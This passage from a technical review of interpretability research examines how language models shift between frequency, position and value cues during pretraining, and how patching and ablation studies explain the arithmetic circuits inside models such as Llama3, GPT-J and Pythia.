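$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin 0.62}{\pi} \approx 0.71$$

of pairs. The regression would still predict 71% of the choices, so frequency would get a drop-one accuracy of only 29 while determining every answer. The same ceiling applies to area. Comparing the heights of the curves therefore favors position.

Chan and colleagues' check on the position cue confirms that drop-one accuracy only loosely tracks how often a model follows a cue. After a trillion tokens of training, the 32-billion-weight OLMo-2 model was asked which of two films had earned more at the box office. On 42% of pairs it picked whichever film was named first, in both orders, but the drop-one accuracy of position was 7.9.

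### Changing the training data

In their controlled experiments, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights from scratch, each for two passes over about a billion tokens of text. Models this small do not learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in sentences that state which of two countries has the larger area, in the same wording as the test questions. They varied the proportion of these sentences and repeated each run with three random starts.

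| Task data | Frequency | Position | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Leads until the end | Stays near zero |
| 0.1% | Same | Leads for a shorter time | Appears around step 2,500 and keeps rising |
| 1% | Same | Never leads | Appears within 1,000 steps, reaches 18 points |

The amount of task data had almost no effect on the frequency strategy, but it determined whether the network ever learned to compare areas. There seems to be a threshold between 0.01% and 0.1%, below which the network keeps using the position strategy. The models with the most task data skipped the position strategy, so it is evidently not a necessary step toward the correct one.

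To test whether these models had simply memorized the answer to each pair, the researchers trained another model with 1% task data but withheld a fifth of the 23,220 country pairs. The value cue became about as important on the withheld pairs as on the others, so the model had learned something about each country that it could apply to new pairs.

A second set of experiments changed how often the names appeared. Names in ordinary text roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are extremely common and most are rare. With the natural distribution in both the text and the task data, the most-mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least-mentioned. The researchers reduced that ratio to 11 by selecting different passages. The early frequency phase then nearly disappeared, and the value strategy appeared sooner and reached a higher drop-one accuracy. This supports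 the claim that uneven name counts cause the frequency strategy and delay the correct one.

Two parts of that result come partly from the method. A network that tends to choose familiar names could keep that tendency without the test revealing it, because all the names are about equally familiar. And once frequency no longer predicts area, it can't substitute for the value cue in the regression, so that cue's ceiling rises from about 29 points toward 50. The earlier appearance of the value strategy is harder to attribute to the method, though Chan and colleagues caution that selecting passages by country also changes what the text is about. In a third task, comparing birth years, the distribution of names in the task data mattered more than in the country tasks, possibly because people's names are much rarer in ordinary text.

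### The same strategies in larger models

The OLMo-2 models learned from natural text without added comparisons. Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints at each of four model sizes, with three wordings of every question. On questions about country area, the frequency strategy led briefly in all four models, followed by the position strategy. Only the two larger models later learned the task.

| Model size (weights) | Value strategy appears after | Accuracy at last checkpoint |
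|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Never | 60.9% |
| 7 billion | Never | 64.7% |
| 13 billion | About 1 trillion tokens | 74.4% |
| 32 billion | About 400 billion tokens | 84.5% |

Both models became less accurate early in pretraining, most likely because they switched from relying on frequency to relying on position, not because they forgot geography. The 7-billion model answered between 65% and 68% of questions correctly at its first four checkpoints and 53% at the fifth. The 13-billion model fell from 68% to 54% between its second and third. If the more frequent country is the larger one in roughly 71% of pairs, a network relying on frequency should score a little under that. A network relying on position should score 50%, because every pair appears in both orders.

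Chan and colleagues then tested the 32-billion-parameter model on all nine of their comparison tasks. Each task had two variants, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the leading cue in 15 of the 18 variants, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller item. The familiar name is usually wrong when the question asks for the smaller item, so the frequency phase can't be early knowledge of the answers.

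### How labels turn overlapping curves into stages

Chan and colleagues describe their results as three phases of learning and label each checkpoint with its "dominant phase", the cue with the highest drop-one accuracy. As in the invented addition example, the label changes wherever two curves cross, however gently they slope, so a slow exchange of influence looks like one cue replacing another. The label also hides the size of the lead. When the researchers retrained the 1-billion model and tested it at step 400, frequency led on the areas of U.S. states with a drop-one accuracy of 11.9 and value led on their populations with 0.2, yet each result fills one cell of a table.

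The strategies coexist within a single checkpoint. At the last checkpoint of the 32-billion model's main training stage, the researchers asked it which of two universities has more students. It picked the correct university in both orders on 53% of pairs and the first-named one in both orders on 37%. Because these figures come from one checkpoint of one model, averaging across runs can't explain the mix. The small models' curves average three runs, so they could slope gently even if each run switched abruptly at a different step. Averaging over trials similarly misled the psychologists who studied addition.

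Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one, which is evidence that the frequency bias outlasts its phase. Part of that gap could arise because area and frequency are correlated. When the more familiar country is the larger one, it tends to be larger by a wider margin, which makes the question easier. But finished models show a similar bias under tighter controls. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the lengths, then balanced the questions so that popularity was unrelated to the order of the names and to whether the model's own numbers ranked the pair correctly. Models of every size were still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the correct answer was the more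 popular name.

Labels do preserve the order in which strategies lead. Across the 18 variants, the strategies that led at some point largely did so in the order frequency, position, value, though some variants skipped one. A table of labels makes this regularity easy to see across many tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest that it arises because the network picks up whichever useful cue is easiest to learn at the time, starting with name counts, then patterns of position, and finally facts about each entity. But the regularity fits both pictures, as does the order in which models learn grammatical skills.

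Other researchers use "phase" to describe how a model's reliance on different cues is changing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines more than 1,400 checkpoints and uses three cues to predict the probability each model gives a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. In the first phase, the weight on word frequency rises. In the second, it falls while the weight on how often the word follows the preceding four rises, and in the third the changes slow down. A new phase therefore doesn't imply that one cue has taken over. The models still gave common words too much probability late in training, and smaller models did so more than larger ones.

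The comparison models therefore behave more like overlapping waves than the phase names suggest. The frequency curve rises and falls, the position curve does the same in models that go on to learn the task, and at least two strategies shape a late checkpoint's answers. It is less clear whether a model chooses between strategies or adds them together. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models followed their own numbers mainly when the two numbers were far apart and the estimates were accurate, which they interpret as a strategic choice. But a network that adds up its cues would also follow its numbers more when they are far apart, because a wider gap contributes more to the sum.

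### Correlated and missing candidates

Drop-one accuracy can make an influential cue look unimportant. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that when a measure removes one variable and refits the model, accuracy falls little if other variables carry the same information. If two cues always agree, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, even if the network depends heavily on the information they share. *iLOCO* (2025) proposes removing both cues together and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing each alone. Chan and colleagues make this comparison possible by also reporting how well every subset of their three cues predicts the choices.

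Regression can also correct a misleading curve. Michaelov and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with two sets of word representations. With one set, the correlation between similarity and the models' predictions peaked at about the same time as the correlation for word frequency, and with the other it peaked later. The first set was also much more strongly correlated with frequency (0.67 to 0.69, against about 0.35 for the second). Once the regression accounted for frequency and word sequences, most of the difference between the two sets disappeared.

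Balancing the questions is stricter, but it discards most of them. Lehmann and colleagues sorted questions by whether each of four cues pointed to the right answer: popularity, order, association with words like "longest", and the model's own numbers. They kept equal numbers from all sixteen combinations. For country populations and the 32-billion OLMo-2 model, 96 of 4,704 questions survived, or one per combination for each of the six wordings. For rivers, 4,032 of 18,643 survived. It helps to start with a large supply of items and check the rarest combination first, because that combination limits how many questions can be kept.

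A missing candidate is more dangerous, because the regression will attribute its influence to listed candidates that resemble it. This problem arose in research on the balance scale. Some children add the number of weights to their distance on each side and compare the sums, a method absent from Siegler's four rules. With three weights at distance 2 against two weights at distance 3, the sums are equal and so are the products, so a child who adds gives the correct answer, "balance". With four weights at distance 1 against two at distance 2, the scale still balances, but the sums are 5 and 4, so the child says the first side will go down. A test without problems of the second kind would count the child as having mastered the task. Hofman and colleagues note that fixing the rules in advance risks overlooking others.

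Results from language models call for similar caution. Lehmann and colleagues found a small but consistent effect of association with size words, a cue absent from Chan and colleagues' final three. They also used each model's own estimates, which exposes an ambiguity in the value cue. That cue relies on true areas, so a network that compares areas properly but has many of them wrong would appear not to compare them. In the middle of training, the 1-billion OLMo-2 model's accuracy on country area fell as low as 44%. Using position alone would give 50%, frequency alone would give more, and true value alone would give 100%. So on the pairs where order did not decide the answer, the model must have favored the smaller country more often than the larger. It may have been preferring unfamiliar names or using an unlisted cue. Drop-one accuracy would not distinguish a preference for frequent names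 from a preference for rare ones, since either makes frequency a good predictor, so the report should also give the sign of the weight.

Chan and colleagues started from a much longer list, including population and GDP as stand-ins for area, before settling on three cues. Trying many candidates helps guard against missing a strategy, but it can still leave much of the behavior unexplained. In *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding*, 14% of children before the lessons fell into a group whose answers matched no proposed strategy, and another 22% fell into a group that the researchers left unclassified. Estimating mixture weights, a method related to the regression, gives shares that add up to 1, but those shares also cover only the strategies on the list.

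### Checkpoints that start too late, and what answers leave out

The first public OLMo-2 checkpoints come after several billion tokens, when the frequency strategy was already fading. Chan and colleagues suspected that they had missed most of the period when it led, so they reran the first 1,000 steps of training for the 1-billion-parameter model and tested it every 200 steps. Frequency led at all five checkpoints on seven of the nine tasks. They may also have missed the start of this period in their small models, where frequency peaked at step 200, the first checkpoint after training began.

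A strategy can also come and go between two saved checkpoints. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, then mention John again as giving someone a drink, and stop just before the recipient's name. The right continuation is "Mary", but early in training the models came to prefer the repeated name. In the 160-million-weight model, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 32% at step 2,000 of 143,000, then recovered to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text kept falling. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which has different aims, uses Pythia checkpoints at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, which would miss the lowest point.

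If a model's earliest available checkpoint comes well after training begins, a researcher might mistake circuit formation for reweighting. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examines which properties of a text predict a geometric measure of a model's internal activity. In the Apertus model, whose earliest available checkpoint follows 210 billion tokens, further training mostly changed the relative importance of predictors that were already in place. Pythia's checkpoints begin near the start of training and show the same organization emerging.

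Even a complete series of answers can identify only strategies, not the mechanisms behind them. Dahiya and Blondin also identified attention heads that seemed to copy the repeated name. When they removed the heads' prompt-specific contributions, the early model's preference for the wrong name weakened. When they changed which name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved to the substituted name. These interventions are evidence of copying, whereas the wrong answers alone would also fit a general tendency to favor whichever name came last. Chan and colleagues have no comparable evidence for their three strategies and leave the mechanisms to future work.

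Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found that a transformer kept using a shortcut after it had learned to follow a chain of variables to the correct value. They trained it on short programs with lines such as "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q", and asked for the value of a variable such as z. Accuracy stayed near 12%, jumped to 56% when the model learned to answer with numbers from the first two lines, and later jumped again, eventually passing 99.9%. Wu and colleagues then used patching to test whether the number reached the end of the program directly, in the early layers, or through the chain of variables. The second-line shortcut had faded, but when the answer was on the first line, patching the direct route still changed the model's answer more than 80% of the time at the end of training. The answers alone could not have revealed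 that the model still used this shortcut, because on those programs it gives the same correct number as following the chain.

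## Showing that several mechanisms work at once: arithmetic inside language models

After testing the candidate strategies on well-chosen questions, a researcher has to look inside a checkpoint to see whether several mechanisms contribute to its answers. Arithmetic in language models is a good case because several groups have analyzed similar models and arrived at four descriptions that seem to conflict. According to these descriptions, the models use a large collection of rules of thumb, two pathways, a set of rotating dials, or a separate circuit for each digit.

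In nearly all of this work, the model is given a problem such as "226 - 68 =" and must produce the whole answer as the next token, in a single forward pass. Most of the models are openly available and have between 1 and 70 billion weights. The results cover answers given without written working, so they do not show the limits of current systems, which can write out their steps or run a calculation in code.

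### Finding the circuit for "226 - 68 ="

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general method or with memorized answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and described Llama3-8B in most detail. Each problem had two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations, and an answer that fits in one token. They looked for circuits using only problems that the model answered correctly. Pythia-6.9B, one of the weaker models, got just 4% of the subtraction problems right, so its subtraction circuit explains only how it solves that small fraction.

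The first step was activation patching. While the model worked on "226 - 68 =", the researchers replaced the activity of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activity on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They scored each part by how much the patch helped the second problem's answer (38) and hurt the original one (158). If $p$ is a probability before patching and $q$ the same probability afterward, the score amounts to

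$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1.$$

Suppose patching lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. Each probability changes by a factor of 2, so the score is 1. Because the score depends on ratios, a part can also score very high by making an improbable answer slightly more probable. If the probability of 38 rose to 0.1 instead, the score would be 50. The same parts scored highest when the researchers used logits instead of probabilities, so the dependence on ratios does not seem to have determined the result.

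Few attention heads in Llama3-8B had much effect on arithmetic. Three of them were used for all four operations. One copied the first number to the last position, another copied the operator there, and the third copied the second number. The first MLP layer added information about each number, such as whether it was greater than 100. MLP layers in the second half of the network then raised the logit of the right answer. A simple classifier trained on the network's activity could identify the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

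The second step was to check whether these parts are enough. The researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic problems, and calculated the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $M$ is the whole model, $c$ is the model with every part outside the circuit averaged, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every part averaged. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average across the four operations, and lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

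This does not mean that the circuit alone answers 96% of questions correctly. Suppose $NL(\emptyset)$ is 0.75, and with only the circuit working, 158 has a logit of 19.8 while some other token has 20. Then $NL(c)$ is 0.99 and the faithfulness is $(0.99-0.75)/(1-0.75) = 0.96$, but the model gives the wrong answer. The averages also come from arithmetic problems, so they still contain what those problems have in common, presumably including the fact that a number should come next, while the circuit accounts for which number it is.

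### Sorting neurons into heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual MLP neurons. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. That makes about 3,200 neurons for each operation over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

To find out what a neuron does, the researchers recorded its activity for every pair of numbers and looked for patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was most active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. It therefore helps with 226 − 68, which is 158. The researchers defined several types of heuristic from these patterns. A neuron might respond to numbers or answers that fall in a certain range, have a certain remainder (as even numbers do), or have a certain pattern of digits. It might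 also respond to problems where the two numbers are the same. For division, some neurons raised the logits of a small set of unrelated answers.

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to heuristics. If 1,000 problems fit a heuristic, it found the 1,000 problems on which a neuron was most active. For heuristics about the answer, it ranked problems by that activity multiplied by how much the neuron promoted the right answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as implementing the heuristic. Of the top neurons, 91% matched at least one heuristic. However, a neuron could match even if 40% of the problems on its list didn't fit the heuristic, it could match several heuristics, and the researchers had chosen the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons. The 91% is the fraction of important neurons that resemble some simple rule, and the rules could explain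 a quite different fraction of the model's behavior.

Rules this crude can combine to give an exact answer that none of them could give alone. Suppose one group of neurons raises the logit of every number from 150 to 180 by 2, a second does the same for every number ending in 8, and a third for every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules, so its logit rises by 6 while no other number's rises by more than 4. This makes 158 about 7.4 times as probable as the numbers that fit only two.

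### Removing heuristics, and what the loss leaves out

Nikankin and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model depends on these neurons. In the first, they set all the neurons of one heuristic type to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fit, and generally fell less on the others.

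In the second, they took a single problem and worked out which heuristics should apply to it. For 226 − 68, these would include neurons that respond when the first number is even and neurons that respond to answers from 150 to 180. Accuracy fell much more when they removed neurons from these heuristics than when they removed the same number from heuristics that did not apply. This is good evidence that several groups of neurons contribute to a single answer, because the researchers could predict from the numbers in a problem which neurons the answer would depend on.

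The model's mistakes also suggest that the contributions add together. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching heuristic neurons, but in total those neurons raised the logit of the right answer slightly less.

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why removing a whole type of heuristic caused a drop of only 29 points. Neurons assigned to a heuristic do not respond to every problem that fits it, and the remaining heuristics still raise the logit of the right answer. The second reason applies to any network with overlapping mechanisms, so removing one part at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose four groups of neurons each add 2 to the logit of 158, for a total of 8, while the closest rival has 5. Removing any one group reduces the lead from 3 to 1. The answer stays the same, so testing the groups one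 at a time would suggest that none of them matters, even though removing any two makes the rival win.

In that example, removing one group leaves the others unchanged. In a real network the others might change, because later parts respond to what earlier parts have added. If removing one group makes a later one more active, performance will drop even less. A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing the remaining parts' contributions to the logits before and after the removal. It also helps to remove parts in pairs or larger sets, and to report the change in the right answer's lead along with accuracy.

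Accuracy and logits may even move in different directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that replacing the activity of some GPT-J neurons with its average raised the correct answer's logit on average but did not improve accuracy. They suspect that the change helped greatly on some problems and made no difference on others.

### A pathway for size and a pathway for the last digit

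The two-pathway description comes from research on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model with a more interpretable one built from "features", each of which responds to a recognizable property of the text. They then traced which features influenced the answer to "36+59=".

One pathway estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other pathway finds the last digit using what amounts to a memorized addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number that ends in 5 and lies within five of 92 is 95. This method needs no separate step for carrying, because the estimate already includes the carry.

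When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 may have come from adding the 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6+6, but the model answered 91, so the match with 9+9 may be a coincidence. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway. These tests set features to the negative of their normal values, which disturbs a model more than switching them off.

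When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Siegler could sort children's trials by the strategies they reported because their solution times were mostly consistent with their reports. A language model's explanation of its own arithmetic evidently can't be used to sort its trials.

### Adding numbers by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They started with how the models represent a number rather than with individual neurons. For a number $a$, they found that the important part of the representation is close to a combination of $a$ itself with the pairs

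$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

Each pair gives the position of a hand on a dial with $T$ marks. On the dial with 10 marks, the hand is at 6 for 36 and at 9 for 59. Turning it 6 marks and then 9 more takes it to 15, which is the same position as 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the dial with 100 marks, the hand ends at 95, and on the dial with 2 marks it ends at "odd". This method is called the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained on modular addition. Because the representation also has a straight-line component that grows with $a$, the researchers call its shape a helix.

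In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the representations of the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into logits. To test the helix, the researchers ran the model on a problem with a different first number and patched in a representation of the original number. At the best layer, patching in the model's real activity raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the layer's activity damaged performance about as much as removing all of that activity.

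The evidence that GPT-J uses this representation is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it adds, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that this step uses trigonometric identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer, and they think this model may use additional methods. They also acknowledge that the Clock might be just one method in an ensemble.

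### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that separate groups of MLP neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three-digit addition and subtraction. To find the neurons for each position, they used the Fisher score, which is high when a neuron's activity distinguishes well between different calculations in that position, such as 7+1 and 2+4 in the units.

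They then patched one group at a time. For example, 347+231=578 and 261+512=773. If the units group works independently, replacing its activity in the first problem with its activity in the second should change 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching the units group raised the average probability of such mixed answers by 31 percentage points, and the mixed answer became the most probable one in 51% of cases. That share was 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. In the 70B model, the shares were only 24% for the units, 15% for the tens and 33.5% for the hundreds.

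The separation is imperfect. Patching the units group in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 points, and 30 of those points went to answers that no combination of the two problems' digits would produce. The circuits are also large, covering an average of 60% of the MLP neurons per layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Part of this difference comes from the method, since a neuron's activity can vary with the digits without affecting the answer much.

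None of these problems involved a carry. Baeumel and colleagues then tested one that did, by taking the units group's activity from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, and patching it into 347+231. If the units group handled carrying, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The patch mostly raised the probability of 572 instead, so the carry is probably computed elsewhere. This leaves a gap in the account, since digit-by-digit addition needs carries to work in general.

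Evidence against this account from the order in which information appears in the model is inconclusive. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained simple classifiers to read information from each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They could identify the sum, and whether there was a carry, almost perfectly by layer 19 of 32, but could identify the sum's separate digits reliably only after about layer 28. If the model assembled the sum from its digits, one would expect the digits to be identifiable first. However, the classifiers for the sum only had to distinguish ten neighboring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. When Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained a classifier for the base version of the model on problems with 990 different answers, its accuracy passed 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92% only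 at layer 29. In both studies, the classifiers show only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

### Competing strategies or parts of one method

The four descriptions can overlap, because one neuron can fit more than one of them. A neuron that responds to even answers could be reading the dial with 2 marks, and it also helps to determine the last digit. A neuron that responds to answers from 900 to 999 gives both a rough size and the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues examined some of the neurons most sensitive to each digit and found heuristics like these, usually in the expected circuit, such as parity in the units circuit and the range from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, though they call this analysis preliminary. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the periodic features as part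 of a wider set.

Mistakes do not separate the accounts well either. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the 10-mark dial's strong influence on the final logits. A model with a last-digit pathway and an imprecise estimate of size would make the same mistakes. Failing to carry would also give answers 10 too low, but the researchers found that such errors were no more common when the units added up to 10 or more.

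To judge whether strategies coexist, it is more important to know whether these mechanisms are strategies at all. A strategy produces an answer to a question, so a pathway that can only determine that the sum ends in 5 is part of a strategy. Three tests can distinguish two complete strategies, A and B, from two parts of one method.

| Test | A and B are complete strategies | A and B are parts of one method |
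|---|---|---|
| Keep A and disable B | A full answer, right or wrong | Only a property of the answer, such as its last digit |
| Disable A and keep B | B's answer | Answers scattered over the possibilities that B leaves open |
| Give A its activity from another question | The answer to one question or the other | A mixture of the two answers |

For the first test, a useful baseline is how often a part would be right by guessing. Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 lie between 0 and 198, and 20 of the numbers in that range end in 5. A model that knew only that the sum ended in 5, and guessed evenly among those 20 numbers, would be right 5% of the time. If it knew only that the sum lay within a certain window of ten numbers, it would be right 10% of the time. A pathway that did far better than this on its own could reasonably be called a strategy.

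Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to this test with a calculation. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, then added numbers using only their positions on the line. The line fit very well ($R^2 = 0.997$), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. The straight-line component is evidently too imprecise to replace the full method. However, the calculation used representations from an early layer and did not run the model with the other components disabled. The same component would be a complete strategy if the line were precise enough, so a pathway could begin as part of a method and become a strategy later in training just by becoming more precise.

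On the second test, suppressing the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that link numbers ending in 6 and 9 to an answer ending in 5 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. This would be expected if the remaining pathway represents only the approximate size of the answer, whereas a complete backup strategy would have given one definite answer.

The mixed answers from Baeumel and colleagues' patching are the most direct evidence on the third. When the researchers patched only the neurons chosen for the units digit, the probability of a mixture like 573 rose by 31 points, while the probability of the other problem's full answer, 773 in the example, rose by only 3. Patching so few digits' neurons made 773 unlikely from the start. But neither 347+231 nor 261+512 equals 573, so a mechanism that computed the whole answer by itself could not have produced it.

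On this evidence, the arithmetic mechanisms found so far are mostly cooperating parts of one method, which narrow down the answer in different ways at the same time. But at least one mechanism is a complete strategy for a narrow set of questions. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond when the two numbers in a subtraction problem are equal and that raise the logit of 0, which is always the right answer to problems such as 226 − 226. The rest of the circuit may well reach the same answer, in which case ablating these neurons would not change the output and the test would miss them.

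This distinction affects how to interpret each part's share of the result. If the last-digit neurons supply 40% of the right answer's lead and the size neurons 60%, those shares do not show that the model has two separate strategies, as a child does with counting and recall. Cooperating parts can all become stronger at the same time, much like the grammatical skills that Evanson and colleagues tracked. A plot of their contributions would then show a lot of overlap but no waves.

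### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Models might also use different strategies for different forms of the same problem. They sometimes solve a sum written in symbols but fail when it is in a story or a line of Python code, or the other way around. Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, use separate neurons for each form. For each form and operation, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly for all three forms.

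In the 8-billion-weight model, this shared set was nearly enough for addition and subtraction. The researchers replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with their average activity and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. With about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, faithfulness on these two operations came close to that of the full model, but multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing only the shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

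They also looked at problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The result shows that the late neurons encode the answer similarly for all three forms. But it doesn't show where the failure began, because copying neurons that carry the right answer would also repair an earlier error, such as an attention head picking up the wrong number.

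The heuristic labels varied more across the three forms than the set of neurons did. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three forms, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication, though the labels for any two forms overlapped by 75% on average. The evidence for a common set of neurons is therefore stronger than the evidence that each neuron follows one fixed rule.

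These models all store each number up to 999 as a single token, and the findings may depend on that. Gemma 2 9B instead writes its answers one digit at a time. Just before the model wrote the hundreds digit, Baeumel and colleagues found a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units. *Convergent Evolution*, a 2026 study of number representations, also trained models from scratch on addition.

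According to *Convergent Evolution*, answers that span several tokens forced the models to compute sums modulo 1,000, which produced circular representations like the dials. Answers that fit in one token allowed several strategies, and which representation emerged depended on the optimizer, the rule that uses the loss to update the weights.

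## Following arithmetic mechanisms through pretraining

We can learn little from a finished model about how its heuristics came to work together. They may have accumulated one after another or displaced an older method, such as recalling particular sums. Researchers can find out by repeating the analysis on earlier checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues did this with Pythia-6.9B, one of the few models of its size with public checkpoints from throughout training.

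They started from the last checkpoint, at step 143,000, and went back 10,000 steps at a time to step 23,000, the earliest one with good arithmetic performance. Even the finished model solves only 30% of the addition problems, 27% of the multiplication problems and far fewer of the subtraction problems. It gets 75% of the division problems right, but half of those have the answer 0 once the remainder is dropped.

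### Three tests on thirteen checkpoints

The researchers first tested when the final heuristic neurons appeared. For each neuron that matched a heuristic at the end of training, they checked whether it already matched the same heuristic at each earlier checkpoint. The proportion that already matched rose gradually over training.

The second test measured how much temporary heuristics contributed. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the circuit's faithfulness with all of that checkpoint's heuristic neurons, then with only those that were also in the final set. On average, the neurons shared with the final set accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and neurons that later lost their role accounted for the other 21%.

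The third test looked for a different mechanism early in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers again ablated the heuristic neurons that match a given problem, removing 5, 10 or 25 per layer and using 50 correctly solved problems per operation. Ablating 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while ablating randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. If the model had also stored the answers elsewhere, it should still have solved some of the problems.

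Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the heuristics emerged steadily and did not replace another mechanism. The third test is good evidence against discrete replacement between steps 23,000 and 143,000, at least for problems the model solved. Gradual reweighting doesn't fit well either, since it requires all the mechanisms to exist from the start, and many of the final neurons did not yet match their heuristics. Lasting coexistence is the closest of the four patterns, though the coexisting parts formed gradually and cooperate on each answer.

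If a set of heuristics only grows, its curves overlap but don't form waves, because no curve falls. In these results, only the temporary neurons that account for the 21% could form a wave.

### What correct answers and backward comparisons leave out

All three tests depend on problems that the model solved, so they could miss a mechanism that mostly produces wrong answers. Pythia-6.9B gets 70% of additions wrong even at the end of training. A shortcut that ignores the carry could cause many of those errors, and its influence could rise and fall without affecting any of the three results. The solved problems also change from one checkpoint to the next, and those solved at early checkpoints may be easier. Using a fixed set of problems and sorting the wrong answers as well as the right ones would address both difficulties.

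The rising curve in the first test is also partly guaranteed, because the final neurons match themselves perfectly at the final checkpoint. Suppose a network always has the same number of heuristic neurons, but a random 5% of them lose their role in every interval and new ones take their place. The proportion of the final neurons already in place $k$ intervals before the end is then

$$0.95^k.$$

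There are twelve intervals between steps 23,000 and 143,000, so the curve would rise smoothly from 54% to 100% without the set ever growing. Also comparing forward from the first checkpoint would distinguish growth from turnover, because if heuristics only accumulate, all the early neurons will still be there at the end. The 21% suggests that Pythia-6.9B had at least some turnover.

### Before step 23,000

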